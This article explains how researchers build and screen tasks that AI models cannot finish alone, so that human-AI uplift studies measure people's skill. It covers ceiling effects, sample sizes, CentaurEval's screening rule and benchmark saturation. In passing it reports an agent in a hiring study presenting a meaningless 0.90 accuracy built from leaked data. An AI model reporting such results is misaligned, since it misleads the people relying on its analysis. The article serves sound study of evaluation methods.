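# Checking that AI cannot solve the tasks by itself in studies of people using AI

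## Why studies of people using AI need tasks the model cannot finish alone

Large language models are AI systems that produce text and computer code in response to written requests. Many people now use them for work such as programming and data analysis. Researchers study whether the models improve this work, which tools help most, and how well people catch a model's mistakes. In a typical experiment, researchers give participants a task, let some or all of them use an AI system, and score what they hand in.

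If the AI system can finish a study's task without the participant, anyone can submit its answer unchanged, and the score reveals almost nothing about the person. Researchers who want to learn about the person therefore look for tasks that the model alone cannot finish. "Model alone" means the AI system with no human help beyond being given the task description.

### Uplift studies, tool comparisons and observation

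An uplift study is an experiment comparing how people perform with and without access to an AI system. Most are randomized controlled trials, which randomly assign people to use the AI or to be in a control group. Despite the name, some of these studies find no uplift. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run such studies or were running one in the summer of 2025. The interviews covered 16 studies, all but one of them randomized trials. Six dealt mainly with biology, and the others with fields such as software engineering, cybersecurity and medicine. The studies had between under 20 and nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110.

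The interviewers sorted the problems they heard about by three kinds of validity. Construct validity concerns whether a study's measures match the idea it is about. One expert on a cybersecurity study worried that if the laboratory tasks were unrealistic, nobody should care about the uplift. Internal validity concerns whether the AI caused the difference between the groups, which becomes doubtful when members of the control group quietly use AI. External validity concerns whether the result carries over to other people and settings. For example, one team studied law students because practicing lawyers cost too much.

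Paskov and colleagues list nine problems, none of which is a model doing the task by itself. The closest they come is suggesting that the field build shared libraries of tasks and work out which are "appropriately difficult". This may be partly because seven of the 16 studies dealt with misuse, where a model that can do everything is the danger being studied rather than a design flaw. The sample was also small and mostly American, with one person from an AI company.

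Other studies give every participant AI but vary the tool. In *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025), participants worked with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, or OpenHands, an agent (a model that can run code, use tools and revise its work over many steps). They completed 25% of tasks correctly with the copilot and 60% with the agent, and nobody solved either data-analysis problem without the agent. A reader would also want to know how often OpenHands solves the same problems without human guidance.

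Other researchers watch people steer an agent and check its work. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) had 20 professionals think aloud while using an agent on a data-science hiring assignment. The researchers chose the assignment because neither a person nor a model could adequately finish it alone in 30 minutes. In *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), 19 developers worked with an agent on open issues (reported bugs and requested changes) in real software projects. These researchers instead asked for issues that code edits could fix, so that the agent would be of some use.

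### Person alone, model alone, person with model

All of these designs involve three performances, even if the researchers don't measure them all: the person alone (H), the model alone (M) and the person with the model (HM). Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, use "augmentation" for a team that beats the person alone (HM > H) and "synergy" for a team that beats both the person alone and the model alone (HM > max(H, M)). A team can achieve augmentation without synergy.

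Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI. (An effect size here is the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores, which allows comparison between studies that use different scales.) People with AI beat people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of the effect sizes came with a measurement of the AI alone, and among those, people with AI scored 0.35 below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. An earlier meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), covered 370 effect sizes from mostly older kinds of AI and found the same pattern. The studies vary enormously, and those that tested the AI alone may be unusual, so neither average is a good prediction for any particular task. Still, more than nine in ten of the 1,955 effect sizes lack a measurement of the AI alone, so nobody can tell from them whether the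 person added anything to what the model would have done.

Vaccaro and colleagues also found that AI helped people most when the AI alone outperformed the person alone. This pattern is consistent with much of the gain coming from people adopting the AI's answers, but the analysis was exploratory and cannot establish the cause.

The models' score on their own can change how we interpret the difference between people's scores with and without them. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave some biology novices a choice of language models and restricted others to ordinary internet search. On one test, the novices without models averaged 0.104 and those with models averaged 0.413, close to a fourfold gain. But the models alone averaged 0.411, almost the same as the assisted novices. On a second test, the assisted novices averaged 0.253,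 well below the 0.492 that the models scored alone. The assisted novices did better than the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, where they scored 0.278 and the best model alone scored 0.211.

This comparison is much simpler when the model fails the tasks. If M is close to zero, max(H, M) is just H, so a team that beats the person has also beaten the better of the two. *CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) presents a programming benchmark designed for this situation, with pass rates of 0.67% for models alone, 18.89% for people alone and 31.11% for the two together.

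*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI research should judge systems by what people achieve with them. It proposes keeping tests of the model alone as an inexpensive first screen that answers a different question. The questions do differ, but studies of people still need the model's score alone (M), because without it a gain from people working alone (H) to people working with the model (HM) has no clear meaning.

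### What goes wrong when the model can do the task

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer-science students take a quiz on web programming and then build a small web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent that edited their code directly. The other half used a chatbot that offered only short generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

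In the chatbot group, students who did better on the quiz built better games. In the agent group, quiz scores did not predict game scores, because nearly everyone's game scored highly. Of the 27 agent users, 25 had at some point copied requirements from the task description into their prompts, and one remarked, "I didn't have to think at all." The students still differed in skill. When Balepur and colleagues asked them questions about their own code, quiz scores predicted how well they answered in both groups, and the agent users did much worse than the chatbot users. The agent ran on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, and with newer models task scores would presumably vary as little or even less.

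Statisticians call this a ceiling effect, a loss of information that occurs because nearly everyone scores at the top. Test designers have long known that an item cannot distinguish between test-takers if everyone passes it or everyone fails it. *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to AI tasks.

A worked example shows how expensive the ceiling gets. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a training course makes people better at working with AI. The model alone solves a share *m* of the tasks, and on those tasks participants simply pass on its answer. On the tasks the model fails, training raises people's success from 20% to 40%. Overall success is then

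*m* + (1 − *m*) × *s*,

where *s* is 0.2 without training and 0.4 with it. If the model solves 90% of tasks, the untrained group succeeds on 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 92% and the trained group on 94%. If it solves 10%, the figures are 28% and 46%. The training is equally good in both cases.

For two groups in which each person attempts one task, the usual approximation for the number of people per group is

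*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. The constant 7.85 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (its power) while holding the risk of a false alarm at 5% (the significance level).

| Model alone solves | Success, untrained | Success, trained | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 40% | about 80 |
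| 10% | 28% | 46% | about 110 |
| 50% | 60% | 70% | about 350 |
| 90% | 92% | 94% | about 2,550 |
| 99% | 99.2% | 99.4% | about 27,300 |

The difference to detect shrinks ninefold between the 10% row and the 90% row, from 18 points to 2. Because the formula squares the difference, this alone would multiply the sample by 81. Scores near the ceiling also vary less, which reduces the increase to a factor of about 23. The 90% row's two groups of 2,550 would make a larger study than any of the 16 that Paskov and colleagues discussed. Even the 10% row's two groups of 110 would make a study twice the size of their median one. Giving each person several tasks would lower both requirements, but the gap between them would remain.

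A larger budget could pay for the 5,100 participants, but it would not fix the other problem, construct validity. In the 90% case, the model accounts for nearly all of every participant's score. The difference between these participants and a control group without AI will be huge, but it measures the benefit of access to the model and provides very little evidence of how skillfully anyone used it. Zhang and colleagues observed that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better on their tests, which makes sense when the models outperform the novices. A researcher who used those scores to measure skill at working with AI would be ranking people partly by how much they deferred to the models.

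The worked example assumes that people pass on the model's answer whenever it is right, but they may not. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK short medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do. Tested alone, the three models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was no better than a control group that could use any method they liked. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out part of the scenario. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of all conversations, but many participants then left it out of their answers.

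A capable model therefore does not guarantee a ceiling effect. The web-game study most likely differed because of how participants gave the task to the model. The medical participants mostly described a situation in a chat, a bit at a time, while the web-game students could paste in written requirements and let the agent work on the files. Programming and data-analysis tasks can usually be handed over the way the students did it, so anyone designing a study around them should probably plan for a ceiling effect.

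Scores can also cluster near the bottom. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a large randomized trial in a physical laboratory, where so few novices in either group completed the main sequence of tasks that the comparison could not show much. A task the model cannot finish alone is useful only if a fair number of people using the model can still make progress on it. The hiring assignment that Ma and colleagues used met that condition, with completeness scores from 0% to 100% and a median of 50%.

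### Studies that do not need such tasks

A study of how much AI speeds up ordinary work should use ordinary tasks, including any the model can do alone. The tasks it can do alone may account for most of the time saved, and leaving them out would bias the estimate.

Studies of learning are exempt for a different reason. They measure what people know or can do after an assistant has been supplying answers, so an assistant that supplies complete answers is what they are meant to study. Anthropic's trial of coding skills belongs to this group, and the web-game study partly does. Its task scores hit a ceiling, but the questions about the students' own code stayed informative, as did a later exercise in which the students extended that code without the agent.

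Misuse research often doesn't need tasks that the model cannot finish alone, either. When the worry is that a novice with a chatbot can do what once took an expert, it matters little whether the novice contributed anything. And Bean and colleagues needed a model that could do the task, so they ran each model 60 times on each scenario to confirm that it could name the conditions. This allowed them to trace the participants' poor results to the conversation between person and model rather than to a lack of medical knowledge in the model.

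A study needs tasks the model cannot finish alone when it uses scores on AI-assisted work to draw conclusions about people: who works better with AI, whether training helps, or what skilled users do differently.

### What "out of reach" means

A task is out of reach when the model alone solves it less often than a set limit. The definition has to state that limit, the model, its tools, the time allowed and what counts as solving the task, and changing any of these can bring the same task within reach.

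Tian and colleagues show that whether a model can finish a task can depend on the information it is given. They built 15 tasks that depend on private conventions, such as a company's choice of 235 rather than 240 as the baseline for a calculation, and wrote the conventions into a separate document of a few kilobytes. Claude Opus 4.8, working as an agent, attempted each task five times with the document and five times without it, under identically worded instructions. It passed 68% of attempts with the document and none without it. Tian and colleagues therefore treat their results as specific to the whole configuration: the model, its tools, its budget, the prompts, and the harness, which is the software that gives the model tools, retries and time.

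The standard of success can matter just as much. On the same scenarios, the models in the medical study named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time but picked the right course of action only 56.3% of the time. In the hiring assignment, the agent produced a complete-looking analysis from a single request and reported an accuracy of about 0.90. That figure was meaningless because the agent had built the outcome from the same data it used to predict it. The analysis would pass a check that every part is present but fail a check that the conclusion follows.

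Ma and colleagues set a time limit of 30 minutes, while the employer that wrote the assignment had given job applicants several days. They found that a model could not do the assignment alone in 30 minutes, but this doesn't show how well an agent would do with a weekend.

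## How tasks are built so that models fail and people can succeed

Researchers have built tasks for these studies in four main ways. They reuse benchmark items that agents have failed, leave out information that the solver has to ask for, add confusing material such as old code, or choose problems unlike those in the models' training data. Models fail each kind of task for a different reason, which largely determines how long the task stays useful.

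### Items that agents have already failed

The easiest method is to look up which tasks an agent has already failed. *Code with Me or for Me?* took its tasks from two public benchmarks, GAIA and SWE-Bench. GAIA questions require web browsing, data processing and some programming, and SWE-Bench tasks require fixing real problems in open-source software. The researchers chose tasks that OpenHands had failed in an earlier evaluation and that most participants could understand. Of the six tasks they chose, two involved data analysis, two fixing bugs and two adding features.

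One GAIA question asked which of two houses in Pearl City, Hawaii, sold for more in 2022. Because this has a one-line answer, the researchers also asked participants to collect and analyze data on at least 50 local home sales. One bug was in a file reader that recognized commands only in upper case. The 20 students had 40 minutes with each tool, and they attempted each of the six tasks only about three times per tool.

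This method doesn't identify why the agent fails, so it gives no reason to expect a person to do better. Some of the failures will also be bad luck. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of solving each of 50 items and a 10% chance of solving each of another 50. After one attempt at each, it will have failed about 10 of the easier items and 45 of the harder ones. If a researcher keeps those 55 items and runs the agent again, it will solve about 8 of the 10 and 4.5 of the 45, or 23% overall, without any help. A further weakness is that the researchers wrote the feature tasks as variants of SWE-Bench items, so the earlier failures were on somewhat different tasks.

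The study ran in April and May 2025, and AI systems can now solve nearly all the tasks in both benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 items that people have checked, Claude Opus 5 solved 97.0% and six other models solved at least 95%, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified leaderboard* (2026). Vals AI has archived the benchmark. On the *GAIA Leaderboard*, the top system, which combines several models, answered 93.36% of the test questions correctly. The maintainers have closed the separate board for GAIA's validation questions as "no longer informative".

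Anyone repeating the method with Claude Opus 5 would have about 15 SWE-bench Verified items to choose from, and the model may have failed some of those because of the harness or the grading. That happened with CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of published research. Princeton University's *HAL*, a leaderboard for agents, ran Claude Opus 4.5 in a different harness and corrected a few grading errors by hand. The score rose so much that *HAL* declared the benchmark solved.

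Newer benchmarks still contain tasks that models fail. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, reports that the model scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks. But a student with 40 minutes may well fail the same tasks that such a model fails. Researchers also have to keep finding new tasks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that models now reach near-maximum scores within months on evaluations that designers expected to stay hard for years.

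### Information that has to be asked for

Organizers of programming contests for beginners face a similar difficulty, because contestants can have an AI tool write the code. *Probeable Problems for Beginner-Level Programming-with-AI Contests* (Pawagi and Kumar, 2024) addresses this with problems that deliberately leave out details. Contestants can recover the details from an oracle, a program that returns the correct output for any input they choose.

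One problem asks for the position of the smallest positive integer in a list. The description leaves out what to return if that integer occurs twice, or if the list has no positive integers. The hidden rules are to return the last position in the first case and −(*n* + 1) in the second, where *n* is the length of the list. Other problems don't include the definition of a term or the type of value to return.

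A model that sees only the description fails because the description omits rules needed to solve the problem, and better reasoning won't recover them. Before the contest, Pawagi and Kumar confirmed that GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT-3.5 and Codeium, another coding assistant, could not solve the problems from the incomplete descriptions. The tools tended to guess the missing rules. A person can succeed by noticing that the description doesn't cover a case and asking the oracle about it.

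Pawagi and Kumar analyzed the work of 26 teams (67 students), who had 90 minutes for five problems and could use any AI tool. On average, their submissions handled only 3.88 of the 19 missing details, about 20%.

Some of even this success comes from guessing. In the list problem, 63% of submissions handled the empty list correctly, but only 26% handled every list without positive integers. Programmers conventionally return −1 when they find nothing, and the hidden rule happens to give the same answer for an empty list, −(0 + 1). A hidden rule therefore prevents a model from solving the task only if it differs from the obvious guess.

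Pawagi and Kumar already had a tool that could solve some of these problems. It uses a model to generate several solutions and looks for inputs on which their outputs differ. Given the list [1, 1], for example, one solution might return the first position and another the last. The difference suggests that the description doesn't specify what to do in that case, so the tool proposes that input as a question for the oracle. The tool would miss a gap that the model filled the same way in every solution.

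*Probing the Unknown* (2025) later used these problems in a large introductory programming course to study how students question the oracle. Other researchers applied the idea to the questions agents ask. *ClarEval* (2026) tested whether eleven coding agents asked about missing requirements before writing code, and *Asking What Matters* (2026) worked on making agents' questions more useful.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding test of current agents. Its 100 tasks are built from real jobs on the freelancing site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent starts with an incomplete request and questions a simulated client, a second model that knows all the requirements. Then one run of the agent writes the software, and a separate run answers questions about what the client wants. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on those questions, and its software passed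 every test in 67 of the 100 tasks. The weakest of the nine models did so in 39.

The conditions favored the agents. They had instructions to clarify important details, and another model checked the client's replies for accuracy and completeness. Real clients are less dependable, and an agent in ordinary use may not ask questions, although OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra does so when the answer could change the outcome. Still, researchers can no longer assume that an incomplete description will make an agent fail.

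When a task leaves out information needed to solve it, whether a model can finish alone depends on who can get that information. If a program provides it, a participant's agent can probably query the program too, so a test of the model alone should give the model the same access. If only the participant can get it, for example by interviewing a member of the research team, even a much better model cannot finish alone.

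That barrier is durable, but the participant may be able to remove it by copying and pasting. In the experiment by Tian and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 68% of attempts when given the document of private conventions. A participant who pasted in such a document would have little left to do on most of those tasks. Scores would then mainly reflect whether people found the information and passed it on. The medical study by Bean and colleagues showed that people often fail to pass information on, so that skill is worth measuring, but it is only one part of working with AI.

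### Diagrams, old code and business rules

CentaurEval starts from ordinary algorithmic problems and adds four complications that occur in software work: vague requirements, diagrams that contain part of the specification, old code with little documentation, and rules specific to a business. Luo and colleagues also add tedious programming and a time limit, so that people have a reason to use the AI.

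One of their tasks is based on a puzzle game. The program has to remove matching pairs from a grid and let the remaining pieces fall. The description doesn't explain what happens when a column becomes empty, but refers to an old prototype, whose code shows that the other columns shift sideways to close the gap. The prototype also contains a trap, because it searches through possible sequences of moves, which is far too slow for the test data.

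When a participant first gave this task to an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4, the agent copied the slow search and got the column rule wrong. The participant told it to ignore the search and keep removing pairs until none were left. The program was still too slow because it rescanned the whole grid after every move. The agent then suggested keeping a queue of changed rows and columns, and wrote about 200 lines of code to do so. The participant found most of the remaining bugs, and the agent fixed them.

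The person's main contribution was to see which parts of the prototype to follow and which to ignore. The column rule was in the code, so no information was missing. An agent that ran the prototype on small grids, worked out the rule and wrote its own faster program would not need the person. Luo and colleagues found the opposite behavior in their logs, where one agent told to "optimize for accuracy" settled on a default loss function (the quantity a machine-learning program tries to minimize) and kept it despite poor results.

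Better models are likely to weaken all four complications. Pawagi and Kumar doubted in 2024 that visual specifications would hold AI back, partly because models were getting better at reading images. OpenAI now reports a score of 0.84 out of 1 for GPT-6 Astra on transcribing printed string-quartet music, up from 0.19 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Software diagrams use different symbols, but they also require a model to read exact relationships from a dense page.

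The SWE-bench Verified scores suggest that existing code is also a weak obstacle, although popular open-source projects are better documented than a forgotten company prototype. Business rules and vague requirements can remain obstacles for longer if only a person knows the details, but a model can find any details that are in the files by reading carefully. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that whether a task needs a person depends on the model, and they tested the models available in GitHub Copilot in July 2025.

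### Unfamiliar problems

A model may also fail because its training data contained little that resembles the task. People have an advantage here if they can learn new rules from a few examples and the model can't.

Using problems published after a model's training data ended used to work even when the problems were easy. Pawagi and Kumar recount that GPT-4 did very well on easy contest problems published before its training data ended in September 2021 and much worse on later ones. But by the time they wrote, in May 2024, GPT-4 Turbo was solving over 80% of the easy problems from the most recent contests.

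People have since lost their advantage on one of the best-known tests of novelty, ARC-AGI-3, which puts a player in small interactive environments and leaves the player to work out the rules. OpenAI reports a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. If a study had relied on this kind of unfamiliarity to keep models from solving its tasks, a single model release would have made those tasks unusable.

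Novel material may still make specialized tasks harder for models. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI worried that exposure to old vulnerabilities had affected the result, so it built another version from vulnerabilities found between June and August 2026. The model scored 39.0% on that version. The newer vulnerabilities may also be harder to exploit, so unfamiliarity may not explain the whole gap.

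Truly new problems take a lot of work to invent, and people have to learn them before they can start. Anthropic has used unusual puzzles in a hiring test, but job candidates have a stronger incentive to learn them than volunteers in a short study do.

### A worked example: difficult wording and difficult problems

Renaming an old problem does not make it unfamiliar. One published CentaurEval task, from the hard data-science group, asks for a "Prime Impact Aggregate" of customer transactions. The program slides a window of *k* transactions along a list. In each window, it adds up all occurrences of the *x* most frequent values, with ties going to the larger value. If the window has fewer than *x* different values, the program adds up the whole window.

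The same problem, with the same tie-break and special case, appears as an exercise on the programming site LeetCode, reproduced in *3321. Find X-Sum of All K-Long Subarrays II* (2024). The example there uses the list 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 2, 3, with *k* = 6 and *x* = 2, which gives three windows:

| Window | How often each value occurs | Values kept | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 | 1 and 2 twice; 3 and 4 once | 1 and 2 | 6 |
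| 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 2 | 2 three times; 1, 3 and 4 once | 2 and 4 | 10 |
| 2, 2, 3, 4, 2, 3 | 2 three times; 3 twice; 4 once | 2 and 3 | 12 |

The second window needs the tie-break. The values 1, 3 and 4 each occur once, so 4 takes the remaining place.

The program also has to be fast. Recounting every window is simple, but with 100,000 transactions and a window of 50,000 it means counting about 2.5 billion values. A faster program keeps the *x* leading values in one sorted structure and the rest in another, and tracks a running total for the leaders. When the window moves by one place, the program updates the counts for the transaction that leaves and the one that enters, moves values between the structures if necessary, and adjusts the total. This takes several million steps for the whole list.

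Luo and colleagues describe this updating as the main challenge. It requires some skill, but it is a known technique for a problem that had been public since October 2024, before most of the models they tested came out. They also note that the description they print is a summary, and that participants and models got a version that was "more verbose to make it hard for LLM parsing". All three of their published examples carry the same note.

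One of the others, in the easy group, is to count the numbers up to *n* that read the same forwards and backwards in binary, for *n* up to a billion. A program can build these numbers directly by mirroring their first halves, and there are only about 65,000 of them below 2³⁰ (just over a billion). This calculation seems unlikely to be why the models failed.

A researcher can separate the two kinds of difficulty by testing the model on both the clear summary and the full text. If *M*(clear) and *M*(full) are its pass rates, then

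1 − *M*(full) = [1 − *M*(clear)] + [*M*(clear) − *M*(full)].

The left side is the model's failure rate on the full text. The first bracket is the part due to the problem, and the second is the part due to the wording. If a model passes 90% of attempts with the summary and 5% with the full text, its failure rate on the full text is 95%, with 10 points due to the problem and 85 due to the wording. A model that reads better could remove the 85 points without being any better at algorithms.

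The CentaurEval quality checks suggest that much of the tasks' difficulty comes from reading the descriptions. Two experts had to confirm that each description was unambiguous and complete, and also that solving the task required interpreting ambiguous or complex requirements. Both can be true if the description contains all the information but makes it hard to find. Making information hard to find is a poor long-term way to keep models from solving the tasks, since they have become very good at finding things in long documents. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% and GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a test of finding the right one of eight similar items in a text of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

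If a task is hard because the underlying problem is hard, it stays hard when models get better at reading the task, but only until a model can solve the problem, which happens sooner if a solution has been published. Tasks that depend on information the model cannot access stay hard for models the longest.

### The cost to realism

Many of these obstacles occur in ordinary work, but task designers exaggerate them. Companies write long-winded specifications, though they rarely add length to confuse a machine. A client might forget to mention ties, but is unlikely to want −(*n* + 1) as the answer for a list with no positive integers. If a participant succeeds by overcoming these exaggerated obstacles, the researcher can't be sure that the same person would do well with an AI agent at work.

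Participants in the CentaurEval study rated its tasks 4.07 out of 5 for realism on average. However, they were students and recent graduates with an average age of 21 and between one and two internships each. Experienced developers would be better judges of whether the tasks resemble their work.

Leaving out some requirements at first is arguably the most realistic way to build a task that models fail and people can complete. Li and colleagues found in the original conversations between Upwork clients and freelancers that requirements missing from the first request often came up later. On average, 69.2% of these appeared in the first quarter of the conversation. A task that starts with a vague request and rewards good early questions therefore resembles paid work quite closely. However, the best agents are learning to do this kind of task.

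Selecting tasks that AI agents fail may leave a peculiar set, even if the benchmark as a whole is realistic. Strong agents may fail a task because a website blocks automated visitors, or because a test checks for something the task description never mentions. Researchers should read the agent's record of each failure before they accept a task.

### When people cannot do the task either

Obstacles meant to stop the model can also stop the participants. This was clearest on the last problem in the contest study, where no submission fully handled any of the missing details. Pawagi and Kumar concluded that their problems were too hard for the time allowed. In the CentaurEval study, people working with Copilot passed only 23.3% of the hard tasks.

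Another of the published CentaurEval examples may be close to impossible. The task is to find the longest palindrome (a sequence that reads the same in both directions) that a path can spell in a network where each node has a letter, without visiting any node twice. LeetCode's *Longest Palindromic Path in Graph* is the same problem but has at most 14 nodes, so a program can track every possible set of visited nodes, of which there are only 2¹⁴, or 16,384.

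Luo and colleagues mention networks of up to several hundred nodes. With 300 nodes there are 2³⁰⁰ possible sets, a 91-digit number and far too many to check one by one. No known method is fast on every large network, either. If all the nodes have the same letter, every path is a palindrome, so the task becomes finding the longest path in a network, which is NP-hard.

Luo and colleagues expect programs to succeed by abandoning unpromising paths early, and two experts tried sample tasks from each template to check that they could be solved. The hidden test networks may therefore be much easier than the worst case. If they aren't, the model's failure on this task isn't evidence that it needs a person's help.

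It is hard to make a task easier for people without also helping the model. For future contests, Pawagi and Kumar propose more practice problems and either fewer contest problems or more time, which would mostly help the students. They also want the program that checks answers to show a few inputs on which a submission fails, but an agent with access to that program could use those inputs just as well.

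## Testing the model on the task without a person

Researchers need to test whether a model can solve a task alone, even when the task's designer has good reasons to expect it to fail. The researcher chooses the models, the harness and the time limit, and defines what counts as solving the task. The models then attempt the task repeatedly, and the researcher keeps or drops it depending on how often they succeed.

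CentaurEval is a useful case because Luo and colleagues published both their rule and its results. They start from two conditions that every task should meet:

Pr(the model alone solves the task) ≤ θ

E[score of a person with the model] − E[score of a person alone] ≥ δ

Here Pr is a probability, E is an average over many people, θ is a small limit and δ is a margin greater than zero. The first condition requires that the model be unlikely to solve the task alone. The second requires that the model give some help, because a task where AI doesn't help would measure only unaided skill. Luo and colleagues wrote the first condition for "any autonomous agent", which nobody could check, so they tested three named models.

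### Choosing the models, the harness and the time

The main model was Claude Sonnet 4, which participants would later use through GitHub Copilot. Luo and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so that they wouldn't include a task just because of one model's particular weakness. They left out OpenAI's o3 because Copilot's agent mode did not offer it. Leaving it out doesn't matter when participants can use only Copilot, but it would matter for a claim that AI in general cannot solve the tasks.

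Luo and colleagues used a program in place of the person. It gave Copilot the task description, ran the visible tests and passed the results back, until the tests passed or time ran out. Copilot could also retry automatically up to 25 times. Each attempt they count is therefore a whole agent run, which is a much stricter test of whether AI can solve the task alone than a one-shot attempt. A failed one-shot attempt is weak evidence that an agent would fail too. In *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark of judgments about scientific ideas, working as an agent often helped models most where their one-shot accuracy was close to chance.

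The time allowed was less equal. Participants had up to 60 minutes per task. The model's runs without a person ended after an average of 203 to 233 seconds, depending on the type of task, presumably because its program passed the visible tests or Copilot ran out of retries. The model alone used about 0.50 million tokens per task, compared with 2.20 million when a person directed it.

Adding a person may therefore help partly by keeping the model working longer. A researcher could measure this part of the benefit by having a program tell the model to keep going until the hour is up.

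### Deciding what counts as success

In CentaurEval, a program succeeds only if it passes every hidden test within limits on running time and memory. Luo and colleagues set those limits by running an efficient and an inefficient reference solution before each evaluation, so that a good program would not fail because the computer was slow. They also recorded the share of tests each program passed.

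Under a standard this strict, a model can complete most of a task and still fail. A correct program that runs too slowly scores zero, the same as an empty file. This standard suits a study that scores its participants the same way, but a study that gives them partial credit should also look at the model's partial credit.

### Applying the rule

Luo and colleagues didn't test 45 fixed tasks. They tested 45 templates, each of which can produce many versions of a task with different numbers, settings and background stories. They accepted a template if it met both of these limits:

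- Claude Sonnet 4 solved at most 1 of 20 versions.
- GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each solved at most 1 of 10 versions.

All 45 templates in the final set met the criteria. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 3 of 900 runs, solving one version of each of three templates and no version of the other 42. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 1 of 450 runs, and GPT-4.1 never succeeded.

Luo and colleagues then ran the study with people. Each of the 45 participants attempted two tasks with Copilot and two without, for a total of 90 attempts in each condition. Participants solved the task in 17 attempts without Copilot and 28 with it. The 95% confidence intervals for the success rates are 12.1% to 28.2% without Copilot and 22.5% to 41.3% with it. These intervals overlap, but a test that compares each participant's results with and without Copilot gives a *p*-value of 0.007.

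| | Tasks fully solved | Average share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.67% | 19.2% |
| Model alone, set-up faults fixed | 2.89% | 30.1% |
| People alone | 18.89% | 33.5% |
| People with the model | 31.11% | 50.3% |

The second row comes from runs in which a researcher repaired faults such as a missing software library. By the strict standard, people alone did more than six times as well as the model. By the share of tests passed, the two scored almost the same, and the model did slightly better on the medium-difficulty tasks (29.2% against 27.5%). A participant who first gives the model the whole task may therefore get back a program that passes a good part of the tests, even though the model cannot fully solve the task.

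The study supports the second condition, a benefit from using the model, only on average. If the attempts were spread evenly, each template had about two attempts with Copilot and two without, far too few to show a benefit on individual templates. The benefit was also larger on the hard tasks, where people solved 2 of 30 alone and 7 of 30 with Copilot, than on the easy tasks, where the number solved rose only from 11 to 13.

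### What a few failures can prove

A model that fails a task 20 times in a row could still have a 10% success rate. If the model's true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of 20 failures is (1 − *p*)²⁰. For *p* = 0.14 this is about 5%, so 20 failures rule out only rates above about 14% with 95% confidence. At the same confidence level, one success in 20 attempts is consistent with rates of up to 22%, and one success in 10 with rates of up to 39%.

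The same arithmetic gives the chance that a template will get through the test by luck:

| True success rate | At most 1 success in 20 | At most 1 success in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 94% | 98% |
| 5% | 74% | 91% |
| 10% | 39% | 74% |
| 20% | 7% | 38% |
| 30% | 0.8% | 15% |

The 20-version test misses only about 7% of templates that the model solves a fifth of the time, but it is poor at detecting those solved 10% of the time, which is twice the limit. Luo and colleagues used the 10-version test, which is weaker still, for the models that participants would not be using. If participants can switch models, every model available to them needs the 20-version test.

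The average over many templates is much more certain than the result for any one of them. Luo and colleagues also ran Claude Sonnet 4 on a fixed set of 450 tasks, ten from each template. It solved three on the first attempt (the 0.67% in the table above, 95% interval 0.23% to 1.94%). They can say with some confidence that the model rarely solves tasks of this kind, but not that its success rate on a particular template is below 5%.

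To show with 95% confidence that the model's success rate on a single template is below 5%, a researcher needs 59 failures in a row, or at most one success in 93 attempts. A study that can pay its participants can usually afford this. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran several models on the 45 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that human annotators had rated as taking longest. Claude Opus 5.5 cost about $0.40 per attempt at list prices, so 59 attempts would cost about $25 per template, or about $1,100 for 45 templates. Luo and colleagues paid their participants about $1,800. Longer tasks would cost more to test.

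### One attempt or ten

A participant who doesn't like the model's first answer can ask again. The relevant figure is then pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If a model has a 5% chance of success per attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A participant could therefore solve a template that just meets CentaurEval's limit just by asking the model again.

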